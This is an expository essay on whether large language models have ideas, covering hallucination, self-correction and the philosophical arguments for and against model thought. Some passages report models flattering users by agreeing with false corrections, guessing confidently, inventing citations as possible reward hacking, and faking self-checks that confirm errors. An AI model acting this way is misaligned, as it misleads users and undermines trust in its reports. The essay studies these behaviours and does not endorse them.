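# Fluent text and self-correcting thought in large language models

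## What language models do and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. The text is usually fluent, meaning that it reads well and sounds plausible, but it is sometimes false even when it sounds certain. A model sometimes makes a mistake, then labels it as a mistake and corrects it a line later, which looks much like thinking. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is thinking, and about whether a language model has ideas at all.

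### How a model learns to write

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, lay out the usual order of training. Developers first collect text, often trillions of tokens of it (tokens are the words and fragments of words into which software cuts a text). In the next stage, pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the collection. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really stands there becomes more probable. Written out, training maximises the sum, over all positions *i*, of

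log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to mark the sentences as true or false, because the text itself supplies the right answer to every prediction.

During pretraining, the model always predicts from the real text, even when its previous prediction was wrong. In use, it picks a token, adds it to the text so far and predicts the next token from the result, so a mistake becomes part of the text it continues from.

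A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, can continue a text but is not yet very useful for answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then with rewards. One kind of reward is based on preferences. People, or another model, compare pairs of responses, a second program learns to predict which response they would prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. This makes the model more helpful, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes a side effect, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. The other kind of reward suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and training makes the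 better attempts more probable.

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, with rewards for checkable answers, to write a lot of intermediate text before they answer. This text is often called a chain of thought. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without this training, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word, went through it letter by letter and answered 1. V3 probably miscounted because a model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which don't show the individual letters. Once R1 has written the letters down, they are part of the text from which it continues. Continuing from its own output lets a model work through a problem in steps, though it also lets a mistake spread.

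### Why fluency and error go together

In pretraining the model sees only examples of fluent language, some features of which are much easier to learn than others. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern gives a stranger's date of birth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares learning such facts to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. However good the algorithm, it will make errors, because the photographs contain no information about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all in the requested format and all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

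Kalai and colleagues also prove that a base model must make errors of this sort even if its training text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a judge. Take a mixture of valid statements and errors, half and half, and count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. This sorting will go wrong at some rate, and the rate sets a floor under the share of errors in what the model generates:

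error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is small as well. If the date never occurred in the training text, the sorting can do little better than chance, and the floor is close to 100%. A related result implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

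The proof about hallucination applies to any program that closely fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it works by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues remark that producing one word at a time is statistically no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. The proof neither supports nor refutes the argument, which some people make, that a language model cannot have ideas because it only predicts the next word.

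Later training could in principle stop the guessing, since a model can always answer "I don't know". Common ways of grading models work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

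| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

On a ranking by accuracy o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, with nearly three times as many falsehoods.

Language models hallucinate considerably less than the early ones did, but they still tend to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule with each question. When a wrong answer lost three points, so that guessing improved the expected score only above 75% confidence, all four models scored below zero, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know". However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for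 "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

It is less certain how much of the trouble comes from later training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared base models with their further-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, with the sharpest rise on questions that included a request for sources. This could be because training rewarded answers that merely look well supported, or because further-trained models follow instructions and so supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

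### Four ways to go on from a wrong line

Arithmetic is a simpler case because anyone can check it. Suppose a school has 20 pencils and buys five boxes of 16. A model writes a neat solution that includes the line "5 × 16 = 96". The correct product is 80, so the school has 100 pencils. Because the model chooses each token partly at random, it can continue from the same line in different ways.

The model may build on the error and write 96 + 20 = 116, where the addition is correct but the total is wrong. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found this pattern in a small reasoning model's attempts at competition mathematics. Errors often arose early and grew through steps that each followed sensibly from the last. From the same point in a solution, the model could sometimes still recover.

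Or the model may write "adding the 20 gives 100" and stop. The total is right, but it does not follow from the written steps, since 96 and 20 make 116. The text does not show how the model reached the right answer. It may have computed the product correctly internally despite what it wrote, it may have reproduced the answer from its training text, or a second error may have cancelled the first.

In a third continuation, the model writes that the line is wrong because five times a whole number ends in 0 or 5, so the product can't be 96. It then gives 5 × 16 as 80 and the total as 100. Self-correction means that a model finds an error in its own output, locates it and repairs it, as it does here.

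In the fourth, the model writes "wait, let me check", counts up in sixteens (16, 32, 48, 64, 80, 96), confirms 96 and arrives at 116. It has counted six boxes, so the error remains even though the passage looks like self-correction. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, notes that a self-check can repeat a false premise from the original reasoning, whereas independent evidence can stop the error from spreading. The rule about multiples of five is independent of the miscount, but a second count in sixteens may not be.

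| Continuation | Reads well | Right total | Looks like self-correction | Is self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on 96 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reaches 100 without comment | Mostly | Yes | No | The text does not show |
| Rejects the line and repairs it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks and confirms 96 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

To produce continuations like these on purpose, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct solutions to school word problems, changed one number, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, are now old, but the experiment found both repairs announced in the text and silent ones. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when it could copy the right number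 from earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number had already appeared twice. Announced repairs depended more on such evidence than silent ones did, so Yee and colleagues proposed that the two kinds of repair have different mechanisms. The line "5 × 16 = 96" is one of the harder cases, because 80 appears nowhere earlier in the solution and the model has to work it out again.

Silent repair may be rarer when the model makes the error itself than when a researcher inserts it. Yee and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a sample of the models' own mistakes. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent repairs in ordinary written reasoning that found only cases where the question had probably appeared in the model's training data, which a remembered answer would explain.

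Models do announce and repair their errors without an experimenter's help. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting written reasoning, describes a long digit-by-digit calculation in which a model wrote that it would borrow one from the thousands but failed to lower the digit. This later produced an impossible value, a single digit equal to 10. Each time this happened, the model went back and changed earlier digits, and a user of the software who read the trace counted several successful corrections. The model could work from a contradiction in its own text. In the pencil problem, 116 is a possible number of pencils, and nothing later in the text would reveal the error.

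### Three questions in one

Whether a language model "really thinks" is at least three questions: whether it has ideas, whether it corrects its errors, and whether an outsider can tell.

Whether a language model has ideas depends partly on what counts as an idea. As a starting point, an idea is something its holder can use in new settings, draw consequences from and give up when it fails. Someone who has the idea of multiplication can apply it to pencils or floor tiles, can work out that a multiple of five ends in 0 or 5, and gives up 96 as an answer on noticing that it ends in 6. People in the debate add conditions to this definition or dispute parts of it. On any version, right answers are not enough to show that a system has the idea, since a pocket calculator gives 80 every time. Nor does a wrong answer rule the idea out, since people who understand multiplication also make mistakes.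 Whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be that system, is a separate question, and a person can hold a firm view about ideas without having one about consciousness. Van Duijn and colleagues also treat consciousness separately from the understanding of language.

Error correction is easier to study, because it is something a model does or fails to do. The main complication is where the correction comes from. In unaided self-correction, the model has no outside information that an error exists. An outside check is a source of correction other than the model's own judgement, such as running a program or testing a formula on numbers. Users can give outside information by accident. Asking "are you sure about the second line?" hints at where an error might be, and researchers who ask models to review their answers have to watch for such hints. Training that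 rewards right answers can also make models write "wait" and try again more often, but the second attempt may not be a real check. Even a real check does not settle whether a model has ideas, since software that repairs damaged files also finds and fixes errors, and hardly anyone credits it with ideas.

An outsider usually has only the text to go on, and the text can be a poor guide. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked models to rate their confidence in their own written reasoning on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.87 when the reasoning was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. A classifier using only surface features of the text scored 0.59 at telling right reasoning from wrong, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity scored 0.95. The models therefore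 carried information about their errors that hardly showed in what they wrote, but the researchers' attempts to use this information to repair the errors failed.

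## The view that models produce fluent text without ideas

Fluent text can make people see a mind where there is none. *LLMorphism* (2026), a paper on how chatbots affect people's picture of themselves, suggests that this happens because almost all open-ended, meaningful language came from people until recently, so it was reasonable to assume a mind behind it. This habit would lead people to credit a chatbot with ideas whether or not it had any, so it cannot by itself show that they are mistaken. Sceptics need further arguments, and they have several about symbols, reference, truth and the use of words like "knows". These arguments often appear together but rest on different premises, so a reply that defeats one may not answer another.

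### Searle's Chinese room

The oldest argument comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who argued against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to which others, and he recognises them only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. With good enough rules, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. If he also answers questions about English stories, both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes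 that it does not understand Chinese either.

*Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, a set of course notes on Searle's later presentation, lays the argument out in steps:

1. Programs are syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
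4. So a program by itself neither amounts to a mind nor is enough to produce one.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. The Chinese room supports it with an example, and the notes add a general reason, that one system of symbols can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for true, the circuit computes "and", but if high stands for false, it computes "or". Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. Searle thought that the symbols in a program, likewise, have meaning only for the people who write and use it.

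Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for thought. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that some other chemistry might do what neurons do. His argument also covers self-correction. The rules could lead the man in the room to write, in Chinese, that his second line was wrong, and then to write a better one, without knowing that he had corrected an error. On this view, the starting definition of an idea should also require that the content belong to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret it.

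The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that the man then contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". The only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that by that standard a stomach might understand, since it too has inputs, outputs and a process in between that one could describe as a program.

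Searle's answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A computer can simulate an older computer that runs out of memory while the real one has plenty. Similarly, the man's honest statement in English that he understands nothing may be weak evidence about whether the system that produces the Chinese answers understands. A defender can exclude the stomach by requiring more than inputs and outputs, since a stomach does not draw consequences from a story or withdraw a mistaken claim. However, these arguments show only that the system might understand.

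Searle's argument covers language models even though they are networks of learned numbers and not rule books. He considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He then imagined a man doing the same job by opening and shutting valves on a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and found no understanding there either. His argument applies to any program, however it came about and however well it performs, so no test result or new mathematical proof could count against it.

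### Bender and Koller's octopus

Searle assumed that a system could handle symbols well enough to fool anyone. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller doubted that a system that learns only from text could do this. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

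The octopus does well at small talk, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no useful answer, and its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A read meaning into them.

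Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers use the expressions to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent that it can convey, and to understand an expression is to get from e to i. A learner that only predicts text is given many members of E but none of I, so it has nothing from which to learn the pairing. More text does not help, because it adds only to E. Bender and Koller similarly argue that a learner given a vast number of Java programs, but never an input or an output, could not work out what the programs do. They also cite research showing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that babies learned to distinguish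 Mandarin speech sounds when they heard them from a person in the room, but not from television or radio.

Many philosophers would reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because they think a word gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other words. Someone who has never seen a coconut can learn from books that coconuts grow on palms, float in water and hurt when they fall on you, and can draw sensible conclusions from this. Bender and Koller accept that text carries such information, but they call what a model learns from it a reflection of meaning, because it never connects to anything outside language. Their case is strong for words like "coconut", since the person with the books already knows what "tree" and "water" refer to, and the octopus in their thought experiment does not. It is weaker for mathematics, where there is nothing to see and understanding multiplication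 may mostly mean understanding how it relates to other operations.

Bender and Koller applied their view to arithmetic. They gave GPT-2, an early model, the words "Three plus five equals", and none of its five continuations was correct. They judged that no model trained only to predict text could do the sum. But within a few years, models could solve some reasoning problems that were not in their training text, with no further training and only a few worked examples in the prompt, as the AI researcher Murray Shanahan observed in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with people's new intentions. A learner that picks up general patterns does not need to memorise every reply, just as people can add without memorising every sum.

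The octopus argument also applies to fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system that has learned only by predicting text. They accept that a system which also learns from photographs, or from how people act on what they hear, could learn some meaning. The term is now often used more broadly. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues also use it for models that handle images, code and commands to tools, and they describe agents that act, observe the effect and adjust what they do. Images give a model something besides text, but they do not guarantee reference. Shanahan notes that a model may say "dog" about a photograph because there is a kennel in it.

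Bender and Koller conceded that some Java code contains tests, which specify the output a program should give for a given input. A learner able to interpret these tests would have a partial link to what programs do. Training that runs a model's code and rewards correct results provides a link of this kind. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it leaves open whether current reasoning models have learned what some of their words refer to.

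### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the sceptical view its best-known name when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a model as stitching together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Their paper was largely about the costs and risks of large models, but the phrase came to be used well beyond that subject. Their description goes further than the octopus argument because it covers how a model produces its text, which researchers can test.

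Some early evidence supported the view that models produce fluent text without ideas. BERT, a 2018 model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. But Bender and Koller recount that its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words could no longer be used to guess the answer.

Later evidence fits this view less well. Researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity contained a representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. A program that only recombined familiar sequences would not need such a representation, so "parrot" is a poor description of this network. The result does not refute the octopus argument, though. The network had never seen a real board, so Bender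 and Koller could still say that it had learned the structure of the notation and not what the notation refers to.

### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter, such as a student who has not done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable, does not care whether a claim is true. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead people about their aims, and soft bullshit if the speaker is only unconcerned with the truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and less sure about the hard kind.

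"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, even when what it writes happens to be true. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which aims at convincing text, not accurate text. Stones are also indifferent to truth, but they do not produce sentences that look like claims. Unlike Searle's argument, this one allows that ChatGPT's sentences are meaningful.

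*When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents that can know and believe things, so applying it to a language model is a category error. Because the paper denies that models are such agents, its objection does not support the view that they have ideas.

A more damaging reply to the claim about design is that training no longer aims only at convincing text. When training rewards answers that can be checked, the truth affects what the model later writes. Rewards for "I don't know" have a similar effect, while preference ratings and tests that favour guessing have the opposite effect. Whether a model is indifferent to truth may therefore depend on how its developers trained it and on the kind of question it gets.

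The hidden signals of error that Yuan and colleagues found don't clearly support either side of this debate. They could mean that models are sensitive to truth, but the models still expressed high confidence in their wrong reasoning, roughly as Frankfurt's bullshitter would.

### Shanahan on "knows" and "thinks"

Shanahan's argument is about the words people use to describe language models. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer, so she might say that both knew it. But Bob understands that Alice is asking a question and wants to find out the answer. He can also look at a map, ask someone else or argue about it, and change his mind. This chatbot can do none of these things. Its core is a model for which "Burundi" is a likely continuation, and knowing that a word is likely to come next is different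 from knowing a fact about Africa. For example, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact.

People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, which does no harm because nobody takes it seriously. Chatbots are convincing enough that users may take words like "thinks" literally, so Shanahan advised users to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

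Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denied having claimed that a model is just a text predictor and so cannot have beliefs, as some readers had concluded. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Shanahan was asking when a word is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. We normally use the word "belief" for creatures that can find things out for themselves. A person asked whether a pot is full, for example, can look inside and report back. A bare model, which only outputs probabilities, is furthest from this. A chatbot is closer because it at least does something. Systems that take in images, search the web or run code are closer still, and a robot with a camera is even closer, so the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens.

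On this scale, many current agents rank well above the simple chatbots of 2022. It also follows that a correction made after an outside check is more plausibly a change of belief than an unaided self-correction, because evidence from outside the model caused the change.

The word "reasons" needs separate treatment because logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. A model's lack of contact with the world is therefore no objection to saying that it reasons. Shanahan's worry in 2022 was whether a model's reasoning could be trusted. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, reaches a conclusion because it follows logically, whereas a model that imitates good arguments may reach it some other way. Proof checkers now remove most of this worry for a finished formal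 proof, though they do not show how the model found it.

Shanahan wrote in the 2022 paper that the internal mechanisms of a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether its words are true. That claim now looks too strong, because the signals Yuan and colleagues found suggest that these mechanisms can be, at least when the words are steps in a piece of reasoning.

### The arguments since 2025

Two developments have changed the systems that these arguments are about. Many models now see images and act, and training now rewards correct answers.

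| Argument | What models supposedly lack | Effect of seeing and acting | Effect of rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Content of their own | None | None |
| Octopus | A link between words and things | Makes some link possible | Makes some link possible |
| Indifference to truth | Concern for truth | Little by itself | Weakens the argument |
| Shanahan on words | The behaviour that "believes" normally describes | Reduces the need for caution | Little by itself |

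Searle thought his argument also applied to robots. Even if some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a robot's camera, and some of those he passes out move its legs, he is still only matching shapes and does not even know that there is a robot. Shanahan, by contrast, thinks a robot that looks and reports back is much closer to having beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Some sceptics have extended their view to reasoning models. In *No, They Aren't Doing That*, a lesson in an online course, Bergstrom and West discuss models of early 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1, which display messages like "I'm analyzing..." while they work. They call these messages bullshit because the messages serve to impress people and do not describe what the program is doing. They also advise against asking a model why it made a mistake. ChatGPT once told them "I misremembered it", although in their view a model does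 not remember anything. They reason from the premise that models produce plausible text and do not think as people do, which assumes much of what they need to prove. Experiments can test their narrower claim that a model cannot report how it reached an answer.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a milder position. It adopts a proposal by Shanahan and colleagues to treat what a chatbot says about itself as role play, like an actor's lines, and leaves open whether an artificial system could have a mind.

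How much recent results should move a sceptic depends on the sceptic's argument. Followers of Searle have no reason to change their minds, since he granted perfect performance from the start. Bender and Koller took more of a risk, because they expected a system that learns only from text to fail a sensitive enough test. They wrote that if such a system learned to translate as well as one trained on translated texts, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A sceptic could say the same about any success, including a new proof, but one who says it every time is making a claim that, like Searle's, no performance could refute.

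## The view that reliable behaviour is enough for thought

Other philosophers think reliable behaviour is enough for thought. On their view, a system has beliefs and ideas if treating it as having them reliably explains and predicts what it does in many kinds of situation. They can accept the starting definition of an idea without adding Searle's requirement that the content belong to the system itself.

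### Turing's test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought the question was too unclear to be worth discussing. In the game's best-known form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by then people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

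Turing relied on conversation because people rely on it with each other. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, yet we assume that other people think. Turing also wrote that teachers use oral examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine in the same way, asking why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

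Millière and Buckner (2026) say in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) describes the resulting puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the test can think, current models pass it, and current models are stochastic parrots that do not think. Followers of Searle reject the first claim. Some experts reject the second because they notice abilities that the models lack. Rapaport thinks what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent, since they tend to accept fluent output at face value either way.

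The first claim is doubtful even for people who judge by behaviour because, as the philosopher Ned Block objected, a machine could pass a behavioural test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Searle raised a different objection, writing that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they think, not how we know that they do. Turing had set that question aside, but the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson tried to answer it.

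### Dennett and Davidson on belief

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can reason from its physical make-up, or from what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also treat it as a rational agent, which he called taking the intentional stance. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given what it could have found out, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Nobody can follow the millions of operations inside a chess program, but a player can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and widely is a believer in the full sense.

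Davidson started from the problem of interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can take it to mean "it is raining" only by assuming that the speaker has noticed the rain. The interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent. Davidson thought this assumption was more than a useful method, because a person can be wrong about 5 × 16 only if they are right about many other things, such as what 5 and 16 are and what multiplying does. Otherwise nothing would make their error a mistake about 5 × 16.

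Both accounts require a fair degree of consistency, since contradictory beliefs predict nothing in particular. Beliefs should also change with the evidence, and actions should fit them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the general view interpretationism and quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, similarly says that in conversation we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the other person may know it.

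Interpretationists hold that we talk about beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, so they look for no further inner fact. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that on this view the patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole are enough for it to have beliefs. Davidson argued that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. For interpretationists, the brain matters because it produces these patterns, but a different mechanism that produced the same patterns would do as well.

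A common objection is that this view counts too many things as believers. Even a thermostat would believe that the room is cold and want it warmer. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view ascribes mental states too freely to AI systems. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case of a believer and saw no sharp line between it and a person. But ascribing beliefs to a thermostat adds almost nothing to our predictions about it, because a description of its design already covers everything it does.

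Davidson was more demanding, and thought that a creature has beliefs only if it has language and grasps that it could be mistaken. He also thought that Turing's test gave the judge too little evidence, because typed messages do not show how the machine's words connect with the things around it. So an interpretationist can have reasons similar to Bender and Koller's for doubting that a text-only chatbot has beliefs.

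### Does a model believe that 5 × 16 is 80?

A single reply of "80" proves little. An interpretationist would look for a pattern, and would choose follow-up questions that rule out simpler explanations.

| What the user says or asks for | What fits the belief | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| How many pencils are in five boxes of 16? | 80 | The model links "80" only to the written sum |
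| What is 80 divided by 16? | 5 | It has stored a phrase that works in one direction |
| What if I add another box of 16? | 96 | It has an isolated fact and draws no consequences |
| I make five boxes 96. Are you sure? | It keeps 80 and gives a reason | It agrees with whatever the user says |
| Sorry, I miscounted, there are six boxes. | It changes the total to 96 | It repeats its earlier answer out of habit |
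| Order one pencil each for five classes of 16. | It orders 80 | Its words have no bearing on what it does |

The two rows about the user's doubts belong together because a believer should keep the total at 80 when someone merely expresses doubt, but change it when the facts change. A pocket calculator gives 80 and 5 when someone types in the sums, but it cannot do the rest, and we can predict its behaviour just from knowing that it multiplies and divides. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recommend such varied tests for AI agents because different processes can produce the same result. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and only seeing them in other situations will show the difference.

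Suppose the model gives in and agrees that five boxes hold 96 pencils. It may have no settled belief, or it may believe the answer is 80 and be trying to please the user, which is a realistic possibility given training on people's preferences. The interpreter can look for a case where the model gains nothing by agreeing, such as the pencil order. If the model still orders 80, the second explanation is better. If it orders 96 and then divides 96 by 16 and gets 5, it is more accurate to say that it believes the answer is 96 during that conversation.

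On this view, self-correction strengthens the case that a model thinks. When a model uses the rule about multiples of five to reject its own answer of 96, it treats something it wrote as an error. On Davidson's account, this counts for more than another right answer, because a believer has to grasp the possibility of being mistaken. A sceptic will say that the model is imitating people who correct themselves. The interpretationist answers that an imitation should fail somewhere, for example on a less familiar sum. If it never does, the interpretationist argues, calling it "imitation" no longer distinguishes it from real self-correction.

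### The case for language models

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest conclusion, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start with the everyday observations that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, and that when a user corrects it about who wrote a book, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

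Cappelen and Dever hold that behaviour is strong evidence of belief, but not that it is enough for belief. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. They argue that the Chinese room and octopus thought experiments likewise show only that good answers could mislead us. A sceptic has to find a specific feature that thought requires and show that language models lack it.

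Shanahan's example of Burundi suggests that a chatbot can answer correctly without knowing anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that we find out what people know by asking them questions, and that without knowledge a model's run of right answers would be an unexplained fluke. But a sceptic can explain the run without assuming knowledge, because the training text contains many true sentences about Africa. That explanation works less well for a problem nobody has written about, so correct answers to new problems are better evidence of knowledge than correct answers about African geography.

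The argument also depends on people being good at recognising minds. Cappelen and Dever put our reliability well above 99%, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker. They add that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly. But we built this record before machines could write fluently, so it is weak evidence of how well we judge machines that can. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry and answer that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This gives their view little support, because the author of a story decides which creatures have minds.

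Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, and ask whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of mind. They find good evidence that models represent things. For example, the network trained on Othello moves did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training data. They are less sure about action. The version of their paper published in 2026 adds evidence from coding agents, which divide a goal into steps, write and test code, and revise the plan when a test fails. It seems natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains a bug and intending to fix it.

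Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, that each session starts with no memory of the last, and that current training gives models habits that vary with the prompt. They conclude that the question is still open. Their first point seems the weakest, since an employee's goals for the day often come from someone else too.

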